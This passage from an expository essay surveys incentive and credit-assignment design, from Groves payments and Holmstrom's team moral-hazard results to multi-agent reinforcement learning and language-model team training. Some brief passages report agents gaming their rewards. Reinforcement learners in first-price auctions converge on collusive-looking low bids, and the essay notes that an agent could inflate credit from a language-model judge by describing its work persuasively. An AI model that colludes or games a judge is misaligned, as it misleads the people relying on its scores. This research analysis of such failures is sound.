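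Tumer and Wolpert object that solving directly for everybody's rules is extraordinarily difficult in all but the simplest problems. With ten sellers and ten possible prices, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations of rules to compare. They also object that the approach depends on the exact modelling and central control they had already rejected for large systems.

If each seller earns a commission on her own sales, both accept every offer and profit falls to 16. Groves wanted pay rules that would lead people with such private interests to act as a team. In his model, a head office allocates resources to divisions, and each division's profit depends only on that allocation and its own manager's decision. A manager who cares only about her own division may send the head office false information to get a larger allocation.

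Under Groves's rule, each manager keeps her division's profit, receives the head's estimate of the other divisions' profits and pays a fixed charge. Groves proves that honest messages and the best decisions then form an equilibrium, provided that one division's conditions reveal nothing about another's. The head can calculate the payments without knowing whether the messages are accurate.

Groves compares his rule with profit sharing, in which every manager gets a salary and a share of the total. Profit sharing also works if the divisions' profits go to the head first, and it requires less information, but one manager's bad decision lowers everyone's pay. Under Groves's rule, a manager's pay still depends on the others' messages but not on their later decisions. This removed some of the noise from what is essentially a team game, 26 years before Wolpert and Tumer's first survey.

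But his reason was that pay should distinguish managers who had decided well from those who had not. He did not study whether managers could learn from it. In a footnote, he granted that a larger share of profit might motivate people more, but he set this aside because economic theory usually assumes that a producer will pursue even an extra penny.

### Ten workers and one output

Agents can also hide what they do. Suppose ten workers each choose an effort e, which adds e to their joint output and has a disutility of e²/2 for the worker. Anyone can measure the total output, but not each worker's contribution. G is output minus the workers' total disutility.

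If the workers split the output equally, each gets a tenth of what she adds. She chooses her effort e to maximise e/10 − e²/2, which gives e = 0.1. Total output is 1, and each worker's net gain is 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095. The best effort for the group is e = 1, where the disutility of a little more effort would equal the output it added. Each worker would then gain 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than five times as much.

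Bengt Holmstrom proved in 1982 that no rule for sharing out exactly the output makes the best efforts an equilibrium. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof, but the example here shows the main idea. Suppose everyone chooses e = 1 and one worker cuts her effort to 0.9. Output falls from 10 to 9.9, and she saves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095. To deter her, her pay must fall by at least 0.095. Since nobody knows who shirked, all ten workers must lose that much, or 0.95 in total. But output fell by only 0.1, so a rule that shares out all of it can't cut total pay by 0.95.

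An outside party can solve the problem by paying each worker the whole output minus a fixed sum of 9. A worker then maximises e − e²/2 and chooses e = 1. Output is 10, so each worker receives 10 − 9 = 1, and her net gain is 0.5. Her payoff is again a difference utility, because it differs from G only by the fixed sum and the other workers' costs of effort.

Total pay equals output only when everyone works properly. If the workers produced 11, each would receive 2 and the outsider would have to add 9 to the output. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) argues that running such unbalanced schemes is a reason to have an owner who is partly separate from the workforce, and that this gives firms an advantage over partnerships.

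But the outsider now profits when the workers fall short. If one worker does nothing, output is 9, each worker's pay falls to 0 and the outsider keeps all 9. The idle worker loses only 0.5, so any bribe between 0.5 and 9 from the outsider leaves both of them better off. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal raised this objection in 1984.

Border describes a scheme in which nobody has to add money. For example, each worker could get 0.9 if output reaches 10 and nothing if it doesn't. Working costs 0.5, so no worker wants to make the group miss the target. But everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because a single worker would have to produce all 10 herself at a cost of 50. The threat to pay nothing is also hard to believe, because if output came to 9.9, the workers would all rather share it than throw it away.

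These results assume that workers care only about average pay. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that if workers dislike risk, unbalanced schemes no longer lead them to the best efforts in general, but a balanced "massacre" contract sometimes does. When output is low, this contract punishes all but one worker. If that worker is chosen by lot and receives what the others lose, workers lose no more on average than under an equal split, but the risk of a large loss may still deter a risk-averse worker from shirking.

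Free riding also appears in the records of real firms. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* fits a model to the payroll of a copper mine that paid bonuses to teams. It attributes two thirds of the bonus system's inefficiency to incentives and free riding within teams, and the rest to the form of the contract. The split depends on the model, since nobody observed what the miners would have done under a perfect contract.

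Hidden information and hidden effort can occur together. *How to share it out* (2017) studies teams whose members can share what they know before choosing efforts that no contract can specify. In a wide range of situations, a simple contract based on rankings leads them to share honestly and choose efficient levels of effort.

### Tasks that are only partly measured

Even with one agent, paying for measured results can lower G if an important part of the job is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on test scores and who may therefore spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

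Their clearest result concerns a builder who divides her time between speed, which the customer can measure, and care, which he can't. She will work a certain number of hours, say 10, without extra pay and doesn't mind how she divides them. Suppose the value of the job is the hours spent on speed times the hours spent on care. With a fixed wage, the customer can ask for 5 hours of each and get a value of 25. If he adds even a small bonus for speed, she puts all her time into speed and the value drops to 0, so the best contract has no bonus.

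This remedy works because the builder has preferences of her own. A program that received the same reward for everything would learn nothing, so the designer of a collective can't deal with a poorly measured G by removing the incentives.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, and tie only the first worker's pay strongly to results. This keeps the incentive for measured tasks from drawing attention away from unmeasured ones. The designer of a collective can apply the same remedy when deciding what each agent controls.

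Their model also gives economists a reason to care about noise. If the tasks don't affect one another's costs, the best commission for a task is

α = B′ / (1 + r·C″·σ²),

where B′ is the benefit of slightly more effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, C″ is how fast extra effort becomes more costly, and σ² is the variance of the measurement. With B′, r and C″ all equal to 1, the commission is 1 for a perfect measurement, 0.5 for a variance of 1 and 0.2 for a variance of 4. Noise weakens the best incentive because workers want compensation for risky pay, even if they know exactly how their effort affects it. Learnability is about agents that don't know this and have to find out.

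Employers can remove some of the noise by comparing workers with one another, which Holmstrom analyses as relative performance evaluation. If bad weather lowers every salesperson's results, an employer can remove much of the effect by subtracting her colleagues' average from her own result, a calculation that resembles a difference utility.

### Is mechanism design too narrow?

Tumer and Wolpert call mechanism design perhaps the closest field to their own, but consider it too narrow. In its usual models, they write, each agent has an inherent utility, the designer can adjust only one part of it, such as a price, and she must often use the same rule for everyone. A designer of programs has neither restriction. Wolpert and Tumer had argued earlier that such a designer doesn't need auctions or other devices to make the agents honest, because she determines their entire psychology.

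This is right when one designer owns all the agents. But the requirement to treat everyone alike is less fundamental than they suggest, because Groves's scheme generally sets prices by a different rule for each division. The relevant difference between agents is whose interests they serve, not whether they are programs. Nisan points out that the internet's parts belong to parties with different goals. If a firm writes a routing program to increase its own profit, the network's designer has to treat the program much as she would treat the firm.

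Tumer and Wolpert also complain that mechanism design usually aims at *Pareto efficiency*, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Few world utilities are highest at such a point. For instance, an auction can give the item to the bidder who values it most and still bring in less money than the seller wanted.

This is too strong as a description of the field. Roger Myerson worked out revenue-maximising auctions in 1981. In a simple case, a single bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Giving her the item free is efficient but earns the seller nothing, while a price of 0.5 sells it half the time and earns 0.25 on average.

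A truthful mechanism can maximise only a narrow range of world utilities. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if agents may have any values over three or more outcomes, and every outcome is possible, a truthful mechanism must maximise a weighted sum of their values plus a fixed bonus for each outcome. Other world utilities are possible only when the designer can rule out some of the values agents might have.

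*Algorithmic mechanism design*, which Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen introduced in 1999, studies these limits for computing tasks. Suppose ten firms each own one machine, and the goal is to finish ten jobs as early as possible. One machine needs 0.99 hours per job and the others need an hour. Groves payments lead to the schedule with the least total work, which gives all ten jobs to the fastest machine and takes 9.9 hours. Giving each machine one job would take one hour. In 2023 George Christodoulou, Elias Koutsoupias and Annamária Kovács proved that, for n machines, no truthful mechanism without randomisation can guarantee a finishing time better than n times the optimum. A designer who owned the machines would know their speeds and so avoid this limit, though the best schedule might still be hard to compute.

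### Learning in mechanisms

Tumer and Wolpert's most important objection to mechanism design is that it has little to offer on how agents behave away from equilibrium. If a designer could choose private utilities freely and agents always reached the best equilibrium, she could just give every agent the world utility, G. Tumer and Wolpert argue that mechanism design is only interesting because of its restrictions on private utilities.

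Truthful mechanisms partly avoid this objection, because an agent's best report doesn't depend on what the others do. But an agent that learns by trial and error may have trouble discovering this. In Vickrey's auction, a bidder who values the item at 70 gets the same result from bidding 60 as from bidding 70, unless the highest rival bid falls between the two. Bidding 70 maximizes her utility, but most rounds give her no evidence that it is the better bid.

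Since 2004, economists and computer scientists have studied learning much more closely. Tim Roughgarden showed in 2009 that many bounds on the price of anarchy also apply to agents that never reach an equilibrium. These bounds hold as long as, over many rounds, no agent would have done noticeably better on average by always making the same move.

The details of the mechanism can still matter a great deal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz simulated repeated auctions between simple reinforcement learners. The learners often settled on bids well below their values, as colluding bidders would, when winners paid their own bids, but not when winners paid the second-highest bid. Telling the learners the lowest bid that would have won made the first kind of auction more competitive. An equilibrium analysis that ignored learning would have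 missed this, which supports Tumer and Wolpert's objection. But the remedy came from within mechanism design, and it gave agents information about moves they had not made, as difference utilities do.

Language models now make some artificial agents look more like the people economists study. A shopping agent serves its user, so the designer of a marketplace can't rewrite its goals. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested such agents in a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, where some models bought for customers and others sold for businesses. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the highest possible total welfare, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. A payment rule that assumes buyers compare offers would not correct this bias,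 so the designer would also have to change when and how the agents see offers.

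## How do today's learning agents share out a common reward?

A designer who owns all the agents doesn't have to bargain with them, but she still has to train them all from a single number that scores the whole collective. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning call this the *credit assignment problem*. They usually start from a team game, in which every agent's reward is the world utility G, and try to make that reward easier to learn from. Most of their methods keep G as each agent's stated objective and change only how the learning algorithm uses it.

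The agents usually train together in a simulator, where a central program can record everything, and later act on their own observations. The designer can therefore use information during training that the agents won't have after deployment.

### A baseline for each agent

Many current learners use a *policy gradient*. An agent's policy, π, gives each action a probability. After each action a, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

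X · ∇log π(a),

where X is the learning signal and ∇log π(a) is the direction that makes a more likely. If X is G, the average step raises the expected value of G. The designer can subtract any baseline b that doesn't depend on the agent's own action, because b contributes nothing to the average step:

Σₐ π(a) · b · ∇log π(a) = b · ∇Σₐ π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The designer of a difference utility has the same freedom in choosing D.

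Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used it in a method called COMA. The signal for agent i is

Aᵢ(s, z) = Q(s, z) − Σₐ πᵢ(a) Q(s, (a, z₋ᵢ)).

Q comes from a *critic*, a neural network that learns to estimate the total future reward after joint move z in state s. With G in place of Q, this is the Aristocrat Utility (AU), weighted by the agent's current probabilities. Foerster and colleagues point out that these weights cause a self-consistency problem for agents that keep running estimates of a utility, but not for COMA, because the baseline's average contribution is zero whatever the weights are.

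Take the player in the ten-player bar who faces four others on night A and five on night B, and suppose she already chooses B nine times out of ten. G is 0.821 if she goes to A and 0.840 if she goes to B. The table shows how far each visit shifts her log-odds of choosing B, before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Signal | After going to A | After going to B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | −0.739 | +0.084 | +0.0017 |
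| COMA, with an exact critic | +0.0156 | +0.0002 | +0.0017 |

The average step is the same with G and with COMA, but with G it is the small remainder of two large steps that nearly cancel, while with COMA both steps are in the right direction. In practice, learners with a shared reward also subtract a baseline, usually the expected return in the current state. This would remove most of the difference between G and COMA if the other players never changed their moves but, unlike COMA's baseline, it can't remove the variation that comes from what the others have just done.

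COMA's signal averages to zero over an agent's own actions, however well or badly the agent behaves. The agent therefore can't be maximising it, so the signal isn't a private utility in the sense that AU is. The agent is still climbing expected G, and the poor equilibria of a team game remain. Foerster and colleagues prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy.

The critic also has to be small enough to train. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint moves, far too many for a network with one output per joint move. COMA's critic takes the other agents' moves as input and needs only five outputs, one for each of the agent's own actions. In StarCraft battles where each unit was controlled by a separate agent with a narrow field of view, COMA beat other methods of its type. Its best agents were competitive with central controllers that had full information.

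### Learning the difference when G has no formula

A critic also helps when the designer can measure G but can't calculate it for joint moves that never happened. Researchers had already tried using a learned function to estimate difference utilities, later called *difference rewards*, but they still had to choose a default action for the subtraction.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) proposes Dr.Reinforce, which applies the subtraction to the immediate reward instead of to the Q that COMA's critic learns. When the reward's formula is unknown, a variant, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a network to predict the reward. This should be easier than learning Q, because every recorded joint move comes with its actual reward, while the correct value of Q changes whenever any agent changes its policy.

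Errors in a learned baseline only add noise, but COMA also takes the first term from its critic. If the critic overrates an action, the agent learns to prefer it.

### Splitting the value of a joint move

In another family of methods, which calculates no difference, each agent i learns a function Qᵢ of its own observations and action. A formula combines these functions into Q_tot, an estimate of the joint move's value. The algorithm adjusts all the parts together until Q_tot fits the rewards. Afterwards each agent takes the action with the highest Qᵢ.

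Value decomposition networks (VDN), from 2017, add the parts up. *QMIX* (2018) allows any formula f(Q₁, …, Qₙ) that never falls when one of its inputs rises, and lets the formula vary with the state of the whole system. Both methods satisfy the condition that the individually best actions together form the jointly best one. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this in one line:

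max f(Q₁(a₁), …, Qₙ(aₙ)) = f(max Q₁(a₁), …, max Qₙ(aₙ)).

Raising any input can't lower f, so f is highest when every input is at its own maximum.

Unlike factoredness, this condition concerns only the best actions, so Qᵢ may rank an agent's poor actions in any order. But it rules out poor equilibria, which factoredness doesn't. In the earlier game where G is 100 if both agents choose 1 and 1 if both choose 0, two agents with factored utilities can get stuck choosing 0. If their individual values meet the new condition for the true G, both choose 1.

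QMIX achieves this by restricting what Q_tot can represent. If f is strictly increasing, Qᵢ ranks agent i's actions just as Q_tot does, whatever the others do, so Qᵢ is factored with respect to Q_tot. Qᵢ also doesn't depend on the others' current moves, which makes it perfectly learnable. QMIX can therefore represent G accurately only in tasks where both properties are possible. In these tasks, the others' moves never change the ranking of an agent's actions, though the ranking may still change with what the agent has observed.

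Suppose two rovers can each help to lift a rock or do one of two other jobs. G is 4 if both lift, −10 if only one tries and drops the rock, and 0 otherwise. If all nine joint moves are equally common in the data, lifting has an average G of −5.3 and either other job −3.3, so under VDN both rovers avoid the rock. They also avoid it under QMIX, because its closest fit gives −7.2 to every joint move that involves lifting and 0 to the rest. That fit has a total squared error of 157, compared with 200 for the best fit that ranks joint lifting highest. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same failure for an idealised QMIX that always finds its closest fit. Real training data come mostly from the agents' current behaviour, so the result may be better or worse than in this calculation.

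### Plain shared rewards on benchmarks

These methods have turned out to be less necessary than their inventors expected. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change a policy. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues gave every agent its own PPO learner with a purely local value estimate. These independent learners did as well as or better than leading methods that learn a joint value. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that PPO-based methods, including MAPPO, which has a central critic, achieved competitive or better results on four sets of tasks with little tuning.

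More recent comparisons give similar results. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) names four methods as the most consistent across its cooperative tasks. Two of them, MAPPO and MAA2C, combine a shared reward with a central critic and have no counterfactual term. A third, QPLEX, is a more flexible relative of QMIX. QMIX was mediocre on most tasks and failed completely on some, and COMA had one of the lowest overall scores.

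These benchmarks compare whole algorithms, so COMA's low score may be due to its critic or update rule rather than its counterfactual baseline. Still, the results are strong evidence that a small team can usually learn from a plain shared reward.

The benchmark results provide much less evidence about large teams. In the earlier example of paired agents, a team game with three pairs needs only about four trials of each action. That hardly matters in a simulator that can run millions of steps, but the number grows with the team. The StarCraft maps have from two to 27 learning units, and *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes battles of eight against nine and ten against eleven as large-scale. So the results are compatible with what Wolpert and Tumer claimed about large collectives, but they don't confirm it.

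Other 2026 papers support the claim more directly. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) states that the variance of a standard policy gradient grows in proportion to the number of agents. It adds a guidance term to each agent's gradient and proves that, under its assumptions, the variance no longer grows with the number of agents. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) finds that, in a simulated drone network, a shared reward becomes less informative as drones join, and that rewarding each drone for its own actions leads to faster learning and better results. Such rewards are safe only when one drone's success doesn't come at the others' expense.

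*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) reports tests with up to 1,000 agents, each controlling a building, and says that centrally trained methods are usually limited to a few dozen. Training took only 27 minutes because all buildings of one type use the same policy. But the method is designed for agents with separable dynamics that are linked by a shared constraint. They coordinate through a common multiplier, which works much like a price, so most of the credit assignment problem does not arise in this kind of task.

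Giving agents individual credit can also introduce noise. *An Axiomatic Framework* builds on Shapley values and adds the changes in all the other agents' estimated values to each agent's reward. This sum has more terms in a larger team, and training was unstable in the larger battles until the researchers limited how much the estimates could change in one update.

### Several answers, one reward

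Language-model agents provide a cleaner test because researchers can keep the learning algorithm the same and change only how they assign credit. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026), several copies of a small model each answer a school mathematics question, a router picks one answer, and only that answer earns a reward.

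A natural rule is to reward only the agent whose answer the router picks. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this leads each agent to maximise its own expected reward, including reward that would otherwise have gone to its competitors. Suppose there are two agents, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8. If both answers are right, agent 1 receives 0.8 on average, although removing it would not change the collective reward. If only agent 2 is right, agent 1's presence lowers the expected collective reward by 0.8, but agent 1 receives 0 rather than a penalty.

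The alternative is to keep the shared reward and subtract a baseline, such as the expected reward without that agent, which can help only by reducing noise. Ben-Gal and Tong found no clear difference between the signals when training three agents. With nine, agents trained on a signal based on removing the agent learned faster than those trained on the shared reward (p = 0.000075) and tolerated twice the learning rate. The nine-agent comparison was preregistered. Learnability would lead us to expect this pattern, although nine is still a small number of agents.

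### Teams with roles

In many language-model teams, the agents work in sequence. They are usually trained with GRPO, which has the team attempt the same question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average across attempts. If all agents in an attempt get the same score, a useful plan is scored as a bad one when a later agent makes a careless mistake.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. This is the Wonderful Life Utility with the null move. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver's credit is a blend of the team's score and its own.

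*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a planner that hands out subtasks to workers with search and programming tools. The paper calls its credit Shapley-based, but computes it by blanking out one worker's contribution and subtracting the resulting score, R₋ₘ, from the actual score, R, without averaging over the orders in which workers could join. Each worker earns 0.9R for the team's success, 0.9(R − R₋ₘ) for its own contribution and a small reward for valid tool calls. Without the tool-call reward, the total is 1.8R − 0.9R₋ₘ, which is a difference utility for the rescaled world utility 1.8R, provided that nothing the worker wrote remains in the blanked-out version.

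The planner's credit is less well aligned. The planner receives both the team's score and the average of its workers' positive contributions. If two workers check the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both contributions are zero. The planner therefore receives more when success depends on a single worker, even if a second check would make the answer more reliable.

C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), assigns credit by replacing a message instead of deleting an agent. If a team communicates only through text and the system records all of it, a program can return to any point, insert a different message and let the later agents respond. A message's credit is the team's average final score with that message minus its average with the alternatives. Wolpert and Tumer avoided such reruns as too demanding, and rerunning a physical system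 may be impossible.

C3 assigns credit more reliably than a learned critic, at least in short chains. In a two-agent team, Chen and colleagues compared each method's ranking of alternative messages with a reference based on 16 fresh reruns per message. C3 reached a rank correlation of 0.69 with four reruns, while a critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29.

The table compares shared and individual credit. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and MuSiQue consists of questions that require several facts.

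| Work | Test | Accuracy with shared reward | With individual credit | Cost of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MATH500 | 74.5% | 82.8% | 10 messages per question instead of 16 |
| Li and colleagues, four models | MATH500 | 60.0, 51.8, 75.4, 78.0% | 61.0, 53.4, 77.6, 79.4% | Extra Solver runs and checks |
| *Who Deserves the Reward?* | MuSiQue | 47.0% | 50.8% | 1,345 seconds per batch instead of 684 |

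C3's gain is the largest, and it is also the best supported because Chen and colleagues trained each team five times. C3 also needs fewer messages, since two plans with four continuations each take ten, while eight separate attempts by two agents take sixteen. But the gain depends on the test, as C3 and the shared reward both scored 93.4 per cent on easier school problems.

Li and colleagues report gains of only one to two points, from single training runs. With 500 problems, sampling error alone is about two points on each figure. Results elsewhere were mixed. On one small competition set, individual credit raised one model's score from 25 to 35 per cent and lowered another's from 57.5 to 45. The comparison also favours individual credit because that method had more computation. There may not have been much credit to divide, since removing the Thinker from three of the trained teams lowered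 their scores by only 1.4 to 4.6 points.

In *Who Deserves the Reward?*, assigning credit individually nearly doubled training time, but the trained team used about 9 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) per question. The paper's headline result is a 14 per cent improvement over multi-agent systems, measured against an average that includes untrained teams. The average gain over the best rival with a shared reward was 1.75 points on four tests. Even after training, only 13 per cent of the calls to workers improved the result.

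None of these results shows that counterfactual credit works for long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues trained only the two-agent team. They also checked whether two halves of their reruns ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Noise rose somewhat, but the correlation fell mainly because the first message made very little difference to the final score in the longer chains. More reruns would reduce the noise but would not make that difference larger.

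Some researchers have a language model assign the credit. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one system in which a model reads the whole conversation and judges each agent's contribution, and another in which a model writes a program that calculates the credit. This avoids reruns, but a judge's assessment depends on what the agent wrote, so an agent could earn more by describing its work persuasively. A difference utility would not reward such persuasion.

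### A swarm with one reward

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, provide the best evidence that language-model teams can do without individual credit. They trained groups of four identical agents that could send messages whenever they liked, with no leader or fixed roles. If at least one agent found the right answer, all four received

R = 1 − 0.25 × (share of the team's token allowance used),

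and otherwise 0. The algorithm compared eight attempts by separate teams at the same problem and gave every token in an attempt the same credit.

In one task, each agent held a private number and one of them had to submit the full sorted list. In the other, the agents searched copies of the same maze for an exit. Teams of eight, twice as many as in training, solved over 25 times as many coordination problems as the strongest alternative. In the maze, communication cut repeated work by nearly half, and the teams beat the same number of independent searchers by up to 9.4 percentage points.

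Rewarding each agent for its own success undermined cooperation. An agent that sends its number to the others uses up tokens and helps only them, so its private utility falls while G may rise. Jha and colleagues conclude that a shared reward is better than selfish rewards, which agrees with the theory. They didn't test a difference utility, so their result doesn't show that a shared reward is the best choice. They also trained with only four agents and added more afterwards, so training never included the noise of a large team.

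### When a reward is only part of what directs the agent

Wolpert and Tumer's agents started with no learned behavior, so their rewards were almost the only thing that shaped what they pursued. A language-model agent has already learned from text, and often from earlier rewards, and it reads instructions before it acts. In *Who Deserves the Reward?*, the planner and the workers are the same model given different instructions.

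A common training rule shows how these influences combine. Besides rewarding the agent, the designer penalises it for moving away from the original model, with a weight β. If π₀(a) is the probability that the original model, given its instructions, would write message a, and U(a) is the expected reward, the best policy under this rule is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(U(a)/β).

An agent with temperature β would behave this way if its private utility were U(a) + β log π₀(a). The designer writes U, but the second term comes from earlier training and the instructions, so the sum may not be perfectly factored even if U is.

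Suppose reporting a discovery to the team raises the expected reward by 1, but the original model would report it only once in a hundred times. With β = 0.1, the trained agent reports it 99.6 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, it does so 7 per cent of the time. If an instruction first raises the original probability to one half, the agent trained with β = 0.5 reports the discovery 88 per cent of the time.

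Even without the penalty, habit influences what an agent learns, because the agent can learn only from messages it tries. If it reports a discovery once in a hundred attempts, 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no report, so the algorithm has no report to compare with the other attempts. Jha and colleagues dealt with this partly outside the reward, by explaining the number task and giving sample messages in the instructions, and by having the maze agents learn from demonstrations first.

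Instructions can also determine which of several equilibria the agents reach. In the fifty pairs, telling every agent to go left would coordinate them immediately, while rewards take many trials to do so. But the designer must already know a good joint move, as with a fixed reward for going left, and a model may not follow the instruction reliably.

Copies of one model also share their habits. In Jha and colleagues' maze, every agent finds the doors of a room listed in the same order, so agents with similar search habits crowd into the same corridors, much as in the El Farol problem. Removing one of several copies that explored the same corridor hardly changes G, so each copy's difference utility is close to zero. That correctly measures what one copy added but doesn't show which other corridor to try.
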